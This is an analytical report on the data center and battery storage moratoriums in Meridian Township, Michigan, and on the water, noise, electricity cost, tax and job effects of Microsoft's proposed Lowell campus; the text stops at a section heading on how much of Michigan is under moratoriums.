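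The township had no application for a storage project either, and its zoning had no rules for one. Trustee Peter Trezise, who moved to introduce the ordinance, told WKAR that "we don't know what we don't know" about the effects of such projects.

The ordinance gives public safety as a reason for the pause and lists "hazard and explosion detection systems" among a storage facility's typical features, but it does not describe a specific danger. Most of its findings repeat the data center ordinance almost word for word, and some fit batteries poorly. For example, one finding cites concern about the energy that storage systems consume, although a battery returns most of the electricity it takes in.

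A pause also protects a township less from storage projects than from data centers. The Michigan Public Service Commission has no say over where a data center goes, but a storage developer may be able to take its project to the commission instead of the township. Cheri Bell, the supervisor of Oshtemo Township, near Kalamazoo, acknowledged this when her board discussed a storage moratorium in November 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Michigan township enacts one year BESS moratorium*. She said a pause would not "solve the problem" but could give the township time to consult professionals. Unlike Meridian, Oshtemo had a developer, NewEdge, that planned to apply in the second half of 2026.

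The state law behind this is Public Act 233, and Oshtemo Township's *PA 233 and BESS* explains to residents what the township can still do under it. Lockport Township's zoning administrator, Douglas Kuhlman, said his township needed its own storage ordinance just to keep a say in future projects, according to Watershed Voice's *Lockport residents raise alarms as battery storage rules advance*. If he is right, Meridian had to finish its rules for its storage pause to be useful.

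### Hendrickson's case for the data center pause

Hendrickson made most of the public case for the data center moratorium. He told WKAR that Meridian would probably never get a proposal, because it has little industrial land that would suit a developer. But data centers had become an issue in nearby communities and across the state, and he wanted the township to be ready. After the vote he also cited concerns about groundwater and power use, and stressed that the pause was temporary.

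When asked whether Meridian was the best place for a data center, he said no, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers, while another stays open* (2026). He added that residents had generally opposed data centers and had good reasons to.

Meridian sometimes uses special use permits for projects that do not fit its zoning categories. Hendrickson said data centers should face at least that much scrutiny, indicating what the permanent rules might require. Microsoft's proposal in Lowell would avoid that kind of review.

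### Was the pause necessary?

The moratorium had few drawbacks for Meridian because no one had proposed a data center there. The township was not delaying any expected tax revenue, and it had no applicant who might sue or leave. The board's unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a real project.

The main cost was legal work. On May 7 the board also renewed its contract with the township's attorneys, Fahey Schultz Burzych Rhodes. Under the contract, the firm charges $6,000 a month for routine advice and bills separately for other work, including "drafting major new ordinances," at up to $230 an hour in the first year. The township would have had to pay for new rules with or without a pause.

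If a proposal was unlikely, the board could have written its rules without a moratorium. The pause would make a difference only if someone applied before the rules were ready.

The board said a project could be proposed at any time. It wrote in its resolution that a pause would let the township write the ordinance "without being concerned about pending applications". That might help Meridian avoid what happened in Lowell Township, where the planning commission had to deal with Microsoft's application while two of its members were also helping to draft Lowell's rules. Rules written before anyone applies are also harder to attack as aimed at one company. In neighboring East Lansing, Mayor Erik Altmann said the city would avoid the backlash seen nearby by proposing stricter zoning from the start, according to Roth (2026), in *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*.

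The shortage of industrial land may also protect Meridian less than Hendrickson suggested. Developers can ask for a rezoning, as Microsoft did in Lowell, though the board could refuse. A small data center might also fit on a site too small for a hyperscale campus. In October 2026, during Meridian's six-month pause, developers said they were exploring a data center in Delhi Township, south of Lansing, according to *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026).

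On balance, the pause was a small precaution against an unlikely event, and it was worth taking if the township used the time to write its rules.

If a developer challenged strict rules as an unlawful ban, Meridian could argue that it has no suitable land for a hyperscale campus, but that argument would be harder to make about a small data center.

### What did the six months produce?

It is unclear whether Meridian finished its rules. News coverage through early December 2026 does not mention a draft ordinance there for data centers or battery storage, an extension of either pause, or a decision to let them expire. The board's fall minutes would show whether it acted.

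In May, the township planned to have its attorneys draft the rules and present them to the planning commission and then the board. Schmitt did not mention a citizens' committee or outside studies in the memo, although the township stated in the ordinance that it wanted to study the local effects of data centers. Hendrickson hoped the work would be finished within six months.

That schedule was tight. Adopting finished rules can take nearly three months, so the attorneys would have needed a draft by about the start of September. Christopher Patterson, who had warned that moratoriums leave little time, is Meridian's lead attorney. But his firm represents more than 250 municipalities and other public bodies in Michigan, so it could borrow from work it had done elsewhere.

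If the board neither adopted rules nor extended the pause, the data center moratorium would expire around December 3. A developer could then apply under the existing zoning, which does not mention data centers, and the township might have to rely on its special use permits. The board could prevent this by passing a resolution before the deadline. Once the moratorium expired, it would probably need a new ordinance and two more meetings.

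Other communities have needed more time. East Lansing extended its data center moratorium in August. On November 24, Oshtemo's board held first readings of ordinances that would extend its pauses on data centers and battery storage through 2027, with final votes due on December 8, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums* (2026).

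### How Meridian and Lowell compare

| | Meridian Township | Lowell Township |
|---|---|---|
| Project at the time of the vote | None | Microsoft was revising its rezoning application |
| Available land | Little suitable industrial land, according to the supervisor | About 235 undeveloped acres beside I-96 |
| Public money at stake | None reported | A $17.5 million state award to prepare the site, and possible tax revenue |
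| Vote on a six-month data center pause | Unanimously in favor, May 19 | 5-2 against, May 18 |
| Who drafts the rules | Township attorneys | A working group of officials and residents |
| Position in early December 2026 | Pause due to end about December 3, outcome unclear | Draft ordinance presented November 16, not yet adopted |

These differences largely explain Meridian's vote. The pause did not delay anyone's project, so board members could support it whatever they thought of data centers.

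They explain Lowell's vote less well. Microsoft's plans gave residents a stronger reason to want a pause, but they also gave the board more to lose if the company left. That risk may have influenced the five members who voted no, but news reports do not quote any of them saying so. Two other members considered the same project, land and state money and voted yes.

Howell and Dorr townships also adopted moratoriums even though developers already had plans or land there. A pending project makes a moratorium more contentious, but Lowell's board did not have to reject one.

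## How much water and noise would the Lowell campus bring?

If Microsoft builds the cooling system it has described, the Lowell campus would probably use little water in routine operation, perhaps as much as 100 homes. But the design is not final, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a figure in gallons for the site. Noise is harder to predict because news coverage of the proposal does not mention a sound study.

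### How the cooling method decides water use

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a cooling system has to carry that heat out of the building. Water use depends mainly on how the system releases the heat outdoors.

Evaporative cooling works the way sweat cools skin. It needs relatively little electricity, but the water that evaporates must be constantly replaced. Hyperscale data centers cooled this way use 1 million to 5 million gallons a day, according to *Big tech data centers target Michigan's resources* (2026), a fact sheet from the environmental group Flow Water Advocates. A campus proposed in Augusta Township, near Ann Arbor, would use more than 1 million gallons a day, as much as about 12,000 people use at home, House reported. In Van Buren Township, a developer expected to use 2 million to 3.6 million gallons a day, although only one of its three buildings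 would have the water-intensive "open loop" cooling, according to the township's *Data Center FAQ* (2026).

Air-cooled chillers work like a home air conditioner, with compressors and fans. They use no water but need more electricity.

In chip-level cooling, often called "closed-loop" cooling, liquid circulates past the computer chips in a sealed loop and carries away their heat. That heat still has to leave the building. Microsoft wrote on its March 2026 display boards that chip-level cooling can work with outside air, evaporative cooling or air-cooled chillers. A closed loop that releases its heat through evaporation could use a lot of water, although people often assume that closed-loop cooling uses almost none.

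The boards also listed the cooling types "anticipated for this project in Michigan", apparently air-cooled chillers and chip-level cooling. That combination would fit Microsoft's statement that its newest data centers use water mainly for people. But "anticipated" is not a commitment, and accounts of the company's plans differ somewhat. Schultz's *Microsoft tries to explain data centers in Gaines Twp* reports that at an open house there the same month, a Microsoft spokesperson described a closed loop that sends heat to "cooling towers", which usually evaporate water. The spokesperson may have used the term loosely, but the discrepancy is a reason for a township to ask about the outdoor equipment as well as the loop.

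Saving water on the site can increase water use at power plants if it takes more electricity, because most American plants make steam and need water to cool it. The University of Michigan guide cites an estimate that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 211 billion gallons through their electricity use, about 12 times as much. Little of the water used to generate the Lowell campus's electricity would likely come from the city's aquifer, and the amount used should fall as Michigan utilities add wind and solar power.

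### The 30,000-gallon estimate

The only public estimate of the Lowell campus's water use is 30,000 gallons a day, a figure city manager Mike Burns discussed in December 2025. He said this was less than half what the city's largest customer used, according to FOX 17's *Debate on data center in Lowell puts spotlight on city's water supply*.

Big Rapids Township's *Data Centers* (2026) equates 300,000 gallons a day with the use of 1,000 homes, or 300 gallons per home. At that rate, 30,000 gallons would supply 100 homes. Other comparisons in the Lowell debate were further off:

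- FOX 17's *Public hearing on potential data center in Lowell postponed* cited an MLive report that the data center would use as much water as 30 homes. With an estimate of 30,000 gallons, each home would have to use 1,000 gallons a day.
- Residents United wrote in *Big Tech Wants Our Community* that an average data center's 300,000 gallons would supply 100,000 homes. That is 3 gallons per home, so the group's number of homes is about 100 times too high.

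The estimate is also small compared with the city's water use and pumping capacity. The City of Lowell's *Water Treatment & Distribution*, an older page on its website, puts average use at 213 million gallons a year, or about 584,000 gallons a day. The data center would add about 5% to that and take 2% of the 1.5 million gallons a day that Burns said the treatment plant could pump.

The city says it must expand the plant to 3 million gallons a day with or without a data center, and that its aquifer can provide 3.5 million. The expansion would take at least three years.

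In December 2025, officials proposed a limit of 500,000 gallons a day, about 86% of the city's average use as listed on that older page. The limit would rule out the largest evaporative systems but still allow nearly 17 times the estimate.

News reports do not give the cooling method or number of buildings that Franklin Partners assumed. The estimate came before Microsoft presented its five-building plan, and Supervisor Jerry Hale called the estimate "a little fuzzy" in FOX 17's report on the suspended application.

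The estimate of 30,000 gallons a day probably includes a wide margin or some water for equipment. Microsoft told visitors in Gaines Township that each building there would have about 50 full-time employees and vendors. Five similar buildings in Lowell would have about 250, so the estimate works out to about 120 gallons a day per person. Most people use less than that at home, and would use far less at work for drinking, handwashing and restrooms.

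Microsoft has not published its own figure to replace it. In March, its spokesperson in Gaines Township did not know how much water the cooling system there would need, either to fill it or to keep it running, but said the amount would be minimal.

### What other data centers use

The best local evidence comes from a data center that the company Switch has run for years in a former office building in Gaines Township. Dan Wells, the township's community development director, said it used about 10 million gallons of water in a year, according to WGVU News' *Gaines Township to consider rezoning for future Microsoft data center* (2025). That is about 27,000 gallons a day, close to the Lowell estimate. Wells said a local car wash used about 7.5 million gallons in the same year. A large data center in the area can therefore run on a modest amount of water, but the Switch site may differ from Microsoft's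 campus in size and cooling.

Microsoft's water use forecasts for other sites vary widely. The company expects its data center in Tyrone, Georgia, to use about 4,000 gallons of water a day once it is running, according to the Town of Tyrone's *Microsoft Data Center Project Information* (2026).

In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, most of Microsoft's campus will have closed-loop cooling that consumes no water. The business group KABA (2025) puts the data center's use at about 8,000 gallons a day, but Wisconsin Public Radio reported an expected peak of 350,000 gallons a day on the hottest days between May and September. Nine days at that peak would use more water than a whole year at 8,000 gallons a day, so the two figures may cover different parts of the campus. Lowell would need to ask for the highest daily use as well as the average, because the treatment plant has to meet demand on the hottest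 days, when residents are also watering their lawns.

### Water for construction and testing

Microsoft's assurance that it will use "very little water" applies to routine operations. Builders also need water to mix concrete, control dust, and fill and test each cooling system before a building opens. Microsoft acknowledged this extra use on its boards but did not estimate it.

In Lowell, contractors could be filling and testing systems in one building while others are already running, for much of the ten-year construction period. A limit on routine water use alone would not cover the water used for this work.

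### Groundwater, wetlands and wastewater

Jamie Thompson, a founding member of Residents United, told FOX 17 that water was her "number one" concern. The group's petition warns of "millions of gallons" a day and of harm to aquifers, private wells and wetlands.

The warning about millions of gallons applies to evaporative cooling, but not to the system Microsoft has described. The petition's complaint that residents have only estimates, which the developers could change, is more justified.

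In Gaines Township, Microsoft offered to use the public water system instead of pumping groundwater for its operations, according to GRIID's *The Microsoft Corporation is presenting so called commitments to the residents* (2026). If Microsoft made the same promise in Lowell, the campus would still use groundwater, because the city's treatment plant draws from wells in an aquifer.

State rules provide some protection by requiring landowners to get approval before operating pumps that can withdraw 70 gallons a minute, or about 100,000 gallons a day. The rules also apply if a new customer's demand leads a public water system to withdraw more. But state officials check for harm to nearby streams and rivers, so their approval may not settle a neighbor's worries about a private well. House (2025) reported that the developer of the Saline Township data center agreed in a legal settlement to use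 closed-loop cooling and monitor the aquifer for decline. Lowell residents have no comparable agreement.

Construction may threaten the wetlands more than cooling does. Heavy equipment compacts soil, and grading can change how water flows across a site. Crews may also pump out groundwater while they build foundations, which can temporarily lower the water table. Residents would need a map of the wetlands, buildings and drainage to judge the risk.

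Wastewater also depends on the cooling method. Evaporative systems can discharge water with altered acidity and high concentrations of treatment chemicals, which some local wastewater plants cannot handle. Closed-loop systems discharge almost nothing in normal use. Some of Microsoft's contain propylene glycol, an antifreeze, and the Microsoft page on water use says the company has it hauled away on the rare occasions it must be removed. If Lowell's campus uses this design, its wastewater would be mostly ordinary sewage. The Right Place's *Covenant Business Park* says the proposed sewer expansion would serve the community's growth for at least 20 years but gives no figure for a data center.

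### Where the noise comes from

Most data center noise comes from electrical transformers and the fans, compressors and pumps that remove heat. Backup generators add more when they run. Dexter Township (2026), northwest of Ann Arbor, received a planning comparison that rated data center noise "moderate to high" because the cooling equipment runs around the clock and generator tests raise the noise level. Ratings for other industrial uses ranged from low to high.

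Air-cooled chillers save water but may make noise harder to control, because they put many fans and compressors outdoors. In *Allentown Data Center* (2025), the engineering firm Kimley-Horn predicted that a Pennsylvania project would exceed the local noise limit with its chillers and substations running, and recommended extra noise control for the rooftop chillers.

Low-pitched sound is a particular problem because it passes through house walls more easily than high-pitched sound. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a large cluster of data centers, found that low-frequency sound bothered some neighbors who could not consciously hear it. A residents' committee in Howell Township reported that generators often produce sound around 75 hertz and cooling equipment between 48 and 98 hertz, near the low end of human hearing.

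### How a sound study works

Before construction, consultants estimate how much sound each machine will make and model how it spreads to neighboring land. They then compare the result, in decibels, with the local limit. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud.

Noise limits often use A-weighted decibels, or dBA, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. A data center can therefore meet a dBA limit and still produce an annoying hum. Limits in C-weighted decibels, or dBC, count more of the low-pitched sound. Regulators can also set a separate limit for each frequency band, as Illinois does.

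The place of measurement matters too. A limit at the data center's own property line is stricter than the same limit at a house farther away. These examples come from a noise study for Coal City (2026), Illinois, a presentation to the City of Wixom (2026), near Detroit, and The Sun Times News' *Ordinances Reviewed by Saline Twp. Planning Commission* (2026):

| Place | Limit in decibels | Where it applies |
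|---|---|---|
| Illinois, for homes near a commercial site | Equivalent to 55 dBA by day and 44 dBA at night | On the residential land, at least 25 feet from the source's property line |
| Saline Township, data center settlement | 55 | Property line |
| Saline Township, proposed general ordinance | 65 | Property line |
| Wixom, outside industrial districts | 60 | Property line of the source |
| Wixom, industrial districts | 70 to 75 by day, 65 to 70 at night | Property line of the source |

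A study for Project Flex in Lyon Township predicted noise levels of 44 dBA, according to Planet Detroit's *Lyon Township data center plan* (2026). That was below the local daytime and nighttime limits, but some residents questioned the study.

Such predictions can change. Kimley-Horn recommended noise control for a Pennsylvania project, but six months later its *Allentown Data Center* (2026) study of the same project predicted levels near or below the limit and dropped the recommendation. The firm counted only the hourly average noise from chillers and transformers because it concluded that the ordinance covered nothing else. Lowell would need to decide whether its limit covers generator tests and short bursts of noise.

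Opponents point out in *No Lowell Data Center* that the township already defines light industry as not creating "excessive off-site noise". Residents can cite that definition, but it sets no decibel limit to enforce. The data center ordinance that the township was still considering in early December 2026 could set one. A sound study for Lowell should also measure existing noise from Interstate 96, which may mask some of the hum by day but less of it late at night.

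### Generators and light

In Gaines Township, Microsoft said it would probably use diesel generators for backup power and offered to run them only during grid emergencies, though operators also need to test generators regularly. On its Lowell boards, the company said it aims to eliminate diesel for backup power by 2030. Some of the buildings could open after then.

Generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can harm the lungs. In Michigan, small emergency engines can be exempt from air permits, but they lose the exemption if a project's total emissions pass certain thresholds, such as 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The site then needs a permit for all its generators together. Microsoft would have to give the number, size and permitted running hours of its generators before anyone could estimate the emissions in Lowell.

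Light is probably a smaller problem. The Dexter comparison rated it low to moderate because data centers have few overnight workers and no outdoor activity. But parking lot and security lights would be a visible change on land that is now undeveloped.

### What has to wait for a site plan

Microsoft said in its *Letter of Introduction* (2026) that it would introduce design details during site plan review. Those details would include the number and position of the chillers and generators, the distance to neighboring homes, and any walls or earth banks to block sound. In Gaines Township, Microsoft showed a design with buildings set back 200 to 300 feet but offered to commit to only 150 feet.

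If the board has already made data centers a permitted use, site plan review may be too late to learn how much water and noise the campus would bring, because the township would have little discretion left. The township could instead require a sound study and a daily water limit before it approves the zoning. To enforce a noise limit, it would also need measurements once the equipment is running, because a study done before construction can only predict the sound.

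## Who would pay for the power, and what would the community gain?

Under rules state regulators approved in November 2025, Microsoft would have to pay for the power lines and substations its campus needs. It is less certain who would end up paying for new power plants, which can outlast a data center's contract. The main local gain would be property tax, probably a few million dollars a year for the city and township if the campus cost $1 billion. Most of the jobs would be in construction.

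### How much electricity would the campus use?

Neither Microsoft nor the township has disclosed how much power the site would need, according to the site's entry in an industry directory, Baxtel's *Microsoft*. At the company's March 2026 open house in Gaines Township, a spokesperson did not know how much power the project there would need and referred the question to Consumers Energy, Schultz reported.

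Opponents wrote in *No Lowell Data Center* that a data center of more than 100 megawatts would use as much power as more than 70,000 homes. The arithmetic is simple:

1. A load of 100 megawatts, running for all 8,760 hours in a year, uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 million kilowatt-hours.
2. A typical Michigan household uses roughly 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 110,000 homes.

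Data centers do not run at full capacity all year, but at an average of 64%, a 100-megawatt campus would use as much electricity as 70,000 Michigan homes. The opponents' comparison is therefore reasonable and may be low.

The 100-megawatt figure is less certain, because the petition gives no source for it and predates Microsoft's five-building plan. The campus could need considerably more power. Baxtel reports that in October 2026 Microsoft filed for state review of a three-building, 422-megawatt campus on 349 acres in Rome, Georgia. At the same power per building, five buildings would need about 700 megawatts. The Lowell site is smaller, though, and scaling by land area gives about 290 megawatts.

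Baxtel also cites local reporting that the campus would use about 50 times as much power as the service area of Lowell Light & Power, the city's utility. If the campus used 100 megawatts, the utility's entire territory would use only 2 megawatts, enough for about 2,200 homes and no businesses. That seems too low, which again suggests a larger campus. At the Saline Township project's cost per megawatt, a 290-megawatt campus would cost about $3.3 billion, more than three times the top of the local estimate.

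Consumers Energy, which would serve the site, announced in July 2025 that it had agreed to supply a data center developer with up to 1,000 megawatts. Baxtel links the agreement to Microsoft and says it may cover Gaines, Lowell and Dorr together, so the 1,000 megawatts is not a forecast for Lowell alone.

### How can a data center affect other customers' bills?

A utility recovers the cost of its power plants and lines through the rates its customers pay. A large new customer can raise or lower those rates, depending on how much the utility has to build.

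Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for those costs. A data center then adds 1 billion kilowatt-hours of sales. If existing plants and lines can handle the load, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour because it is spread over more sales. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new equipment and spreads the cost over everyone, the figure rises to 10.9 cents. If the data center then closes, the remaining customers have to cover all the fixed costs, including the new equipment, at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

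Utilities use the term "stranded asset" for equipment left without enough customers to pay for it. Consumers Energy itself raised this risk in a filing quoted in Bridge Michigan's *As data center boom hits Michigan, utilities hedge against a bust*. Laura Connolly, the utility's director of cost and pricing, wrote that data centers can "pick up shop" more easily because they have few employees and little need for local suppliers.

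Evidence from other states is mixed. The University of Michigan guide notes reports of rising rates in Virginia and Ohio, which have many data centers. But it also cites national research finding that rates typically fell in states with growing demand, relative to other states. It is hard to know what rates would have been without the data centers.

Consumers Energy senior vice president Lauren Snyder said "Rates will go down" at Microsoft's Lowell open house, according to FOX 17's *Lowell neighbors speak with Microsoft, Consumers Energy about proposed data center*. Two days earlier in Gaines Township, utility spokesman Matt Johnson was more cautious. Asked whether bills would rise as more data centers opened, he said the utility was committed to affordability and that energy prices had risen gradually, like grocery prices, according to WOOD Radio's *Microsoft updates residents in Gaines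 Township about data center plans* (2026).

Snyder's prediction could come true if Microsoft paid more than the cost of serving it. But other expenses, such as replacing old lines, could still raise bills, and a household would have trouble telling the two effects apart. In October, Newman (2026) reported in *Fact check* that data centers were not raising Michigan's electricity rates, "at least not yet". That is weak evidence about future rates, because the state's first hyperscale data center was still under construction that summer.

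### What terms did the state set?

On November 6, 2025, the Michigan Public Service Commission approved special terms for Consumers Energy's largest customers (*MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers*, 2025). Commissioner Katherine Peretick said no other customer "may subsidize the costs or have their electric rates raised" because of a new large load, according to Planet Detroit.

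The main terms below come from Varnum's *MPSC Approves Consumers Energy Tariff for Large Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's summary, and Particle News' *Michigan Regulators Approve Strict Tariff for 100MW Data Centers on Consumers Energy*:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | At least 100 megawatts, at one site or in total across commonly owned sites of at least 20 megawatts each |
| Contract length | At least 15 years, with up to five years to build up to full use |
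| Minimum monthly bill | Based on 80% of the contracted capacity |
| Leaving early | An exit fee, with collateral equal to half of it |
| Proposal fee | $100,000 |
| State review | Consumers Energy must seek approval for each customer and show that other customers will not pay for the lines and substations it needs |

The minimum bill is the main protection against a data center using less power than planned. If Microsoft contracted for 100 megawatts and used only 30, it would still pay as if it had used 80.

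The rule on combining sites makes it hard to avoid the terms by splitting up a project. If Microsoft built 60 megawatts in Lowell and 60 in Gaines Township, for example, the terms would apply to both.

Lowell's construction schedule fits the terms less well, because Microsoft described about ten years of building and a contract allows only five years to reach full use. The company might contract for the campus in stages, or pay for capacity before finishing the buildings that would use it.

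### What do the terms leave open?

A 15-year contract can end long before customers finish paying for a power plant. Gas plants can take 30 years to pay off, according to *Michigan’s Public Service Commission Grapples with AI Data Center Load* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the Sierra Club in several of the commission's cases. If Consumers Energy built a plant mainly for data centers and they left after 15 years, other customers could end up paying the rest of the cost unless the utility found new buyers for the power.

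Microsoft may well stay longer. Baxtel reported that in October 2026 the company changed its accounts to extend the expected useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. But that accounting estimate does not require Microsoft to keep buying electricity in Lowell.

The terms also do not settle how customers will share the utility's wider costs. Consumers Energy says large customers must pay for generation as well as power lines, but the commission divides many of those costs among households, businesses and industry in general rate cases. Earthjustice listed a Consumers Energy rate case among the 2026 proceedings that would examine data centers' share. It also expected the utility to file a long-term supply plan in September, showing which plants it would need and their cost.

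The new load could also make Michigan's clean energy targets harder to meet. In *Michigan Regulators Approve the State’s First Data Center Tariff Provisions*, Earthjustice welcomed the ratepayer protections but criticized the commission for leaving clean energy to other cases.

Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents consumers before the commission, petitioned it in December 2025 to reconsider its order. Consumers Energy said in *Company Supports Responsible Economic Growth for Michigan* (2025) that her challenge had "no merit" and would undo protections for customers. Baxtel's entry, updated in November 2026, still lists the original terms as those that would apply in Lowell.

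Nessel raised a broader objection when the commission approved a contract between another utility, DTE, and the Saline Township data center. She said nobody could verify the promised protections without seeing the unredacted contract, according to WHMI's *MPSC Approves DTE’s Application To Service Saline Data Center*. Consumers Energy would also have to file a contract for Microsoft. If it redacted the price, the exit fee or the capacity, Lowell residents would have to trust the commission's judgment that they were not paying for the campus.

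The township cannot set electric rates. Microsoft pledged on its open house boards to pay rates "high enough to cover our electricity costs", which is more specific than its "fair share" promise. The commission's terms are a stronger safeguard than either statement because the state can enforce them.

### The state tax exemption

Michigan normally charges a 6% sales or use tax on equipment. A 2024 law exempts purchases for large "enterprise" data centers, so a company that spent $1 billion on servers and other qualifying equipment would save $60 million, and it would save again whenever it replaced the servers. The exemption lasts until 2050, or 2065 for data centers on brownfields, which are previously developed and often contaminated sites.

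The University of Michigan guide lists the conditions. A company must:

- invest at least $250 million in equipment;
- create 30 jobs paying at least 150% of a median wage set by the state;
- use municipal water;
- meet a recognized green building standard within three years;
- get 90% of its electricity from clean sources, although the guide calls the interpretation of this rule unclear;
- pay an electric rate that prevents residential customers from subsidizing it.

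The company must also get local approval for any property tax break. If the state revokes its certificate, it has to repay the exempted tax, or half of it if the revocation comes ten years after certification.

The Lowell campus could probably meet the jobs and water conditions easily, but the deadline is more of a constraint. The Michigan Strategic Fund, a state development agency, must certify the data center before the company makes its exempt purchases, and the fund cannot issue new certificates after December 31, 2029. A six-month moratorium in 2026 would have left Microsoft plenty of time, but a dispute lasting several years might not.

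Critics consider the exemption too generous for the few jobs it requires. Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) cites an estimate that it could cost the state $90 million by 2065. That figure looks low, because at a 6% tax rate it represents only $1.5 billion of purchases, while the price of the Saline Township project alone is $16 billion. The cost also depends on how many data centers would have come to Michigan without the exemption, since the state loses no tax on equipment that a company would otherwise have installed elsewhere.

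Proposals in 2026 to repeal the exemption would make the Lowell campus more expensive for Microsoft if they passed before the campus was certified. They would not change the local property tax rate. Microsoft's commitments in Lowell do not prevent it from claiming the exemption.

### How much property tax would Lowell receive?

The city and township have said the data center could generate "millions" in property tax, FOX 17 reported, but they do not appear to have published a detailed estimate. Their revenue-sharing agreement allows a rough calculation.

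Michigan taxes property on a taxable value that starts at half its market value. The state assumes that equipment loses value quickly. Under the 2026 schedule in the University of Michigan guide, it values most data center equipment at 60% of its installed cost in the first year and 8% when it is seven years old.

Suppose Microsoft spent $500 million on buildings and $500 million on equipment, and the buildings kept their value. At the agreed rates of 9.7 mills for the city and 6 for the township, the annual revenue would be:

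| | First year | When the equipment is seven years old |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable value | $400 million | $270 million |
| City of Lowell | $3.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Lowell Township | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Total | $6.3 million | $4.2 million |

The total would be half as much for a $500 million campus and higher for one costing several billion. New servers would raise revenue again, so it would rise and fall with Microsoft's replacement schedule. Building in stages would smooth these swings but delay the full revenue.

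A data center proposed in Mason, south of Lansing, would bring that city a roughly similar amount, an estimated $7.6 million a year, and raise its total revenue to about $12 million, according to WKAR's *Mason data center proposal would more than double city's tax revenue* (2026).

Microsoft's offer to forgo abatements is valuable because these tax breaks can be large. Oracle initially sought a 50% cut for 12 years in Saline Township, according to Michigan Public. A similar cut would cost the city and township about $3.1 million in the first year of the Lowell example.

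But the offer does not guarantee a particular payment, because the state could change its depreciation schedule or Microsoft could dispute an assessment. The University of Michigan guide suggests asking a developer for a property tax guarantee, which sets a minimum payment. Dickinson County, in the Upper Peninsula, obtained one from the developers of a solar project. Lowell could also ask for one, but it could not make the guarantee a condition of rezoning.

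The development agreement that officials described in December 2025 would put the data center's property taxes toward the $10 million water plant expansion, according to FOX 17. In the example above, covering that cost would take more than a year and a half of the city and township's combined revenue. If Microsoft paid for the expansion separately, as its open house boards suggest it does for water upgrades, the taxes could go to police, roads and other services.

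### Would the schools benefit?

Microsoft said that forgoing abatements would ensure its taxes "directly" support local schools. For the classroom budget, that is mostly wrong.

Michigan largely bases a school district's operating money on how many students it has. Part of that money comes from local taxes on businesses and other property that is not a primary home, and the state supplies the rest. When a data center pays more local tax, the state generally contributes less. After a developer made a similar suggestion in Saline, The Saline Post corrected it, reporting that the taxes would not give the district more money for teachers' salaries.

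School bonds work differently because a district collects only enough tax to make its scheduled payments, so a large new taxpayer lowers the rate for everyone else. If a district owed $10 million a year and had a tax base of $2 billion, it would need 5 mills. Adding $400 million to the base would reduce that to about 4.2 mills and save the owner of a home with a taxable value of $100,000 $83 a year. The district would still owe the same amount, as Howell Township explained to its residents.

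Other local bodies could gain money to spend. The Saline Post expected more revenue for its county's intermediate school district, which serves several districts, and for the community college. Lowell's counterparts would be the Kent Intermediate School District and Grand Rapids Community College. Kent County would also collect tax on the campus.

### How many jobs would it create?

Before Microsoft came forward, local officials estimated construction and permanent jobs separately for Lowell. For comparison, Microsoft (2026) covers its first facility in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and *Facts Over Fear*, from the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, an independent policy group, covers hyperscale projects in general.

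| Project | Construction | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowell, local officials' estimate | Up to 2,000 | 250 to 400 |
| Lowell, at the staffing Microsoft expects per building in Gaines Township | No figure | About 250 |
| Microsoft's first facility in Mount Pleasant | Nearly 10,000 over two years | Nearly 550 |
| Typical hyperscale project | Often thousands | About 100 |

The Mount Pleasant construction figure counts everyone who worked on the project over two years, so the number on site on any given day would have been much lower. About 250 is the most useful estimate of permanent jobs in Lowell because it is based on Microsoft's own plans for a nearby site.

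Not all 250 would work for Microsoft. The Gaines figure combines "employees and vendors", and Microsoft's Lowell boards list security contractors among the operations staff. According to a University of Michigan (2025) paper, contractors often fill support jobs such as janitorial work, usually without union protection, benefits or job security. The boards also list engineers and IT staff, whose jobs are likely to pay better but may go to people from outside Lowell.

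The building trades are mainly interested in the construction work. Ryan Bennett, business manager of a Plumbers and Pipefitters union, told the planning commission's June meeting that Microsoft's growing openness had been "very helpful". If the community wanted data centers, he said, the union wanted local residents to build them and to have a path into the trades, according to FOX 17. A ten-year project could especially help with that, since it could employ an apprentice through an entire training program and for several years afterward.

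Bennett's support depended on local hiring, which Microsoft has not guaranteed. The company promised to invest in training construction workers, but according to its boards, its "partners" lead the hiring. Bennett lives in Twin Lake, near Muskegon, which suggests that a union may count workers from much of West Michigan as local. Lowell would get some of the workers' spending and most of the construction traffic.

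Many residents doubt the gains are worth it. Jim Turner told FOX 17 at the March open house that he had started out neutral but turned against the project as he learned more. He said the tax base "would be nice", but not if the project destroyed the environment. At the January board meeting, another resident asked for stores or factories instead, "places that we can go to work that are local".

A factory or business park could employ many more people than a data center. The Right Place projected 3,000 jobs at Covenant Business Park, about 12 times as many as a five-building data center would have at the Gaines staffing level. But the site has stood undeveloped for decades, and no manufacturer has publicly proposed to build there. If the land would otherwise remain farmland for another decade, 250 jobs and a few million dollars a year would be a clear gain in income. If the new water and sewer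 lines, partly funded by a state grant, would soon attract other employers, the township would give up much more by committing the land to Microsoft.

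## How much of Michigan is under a moratorium?

In late April 2026, moratoriums covered about 2.5% of Michigan's land, according to the most detailed count available. The share in early December is unknown. Townships kept adopting moratoriums through the fall, but many earlier ones had reached their end dates.

### MLive's count

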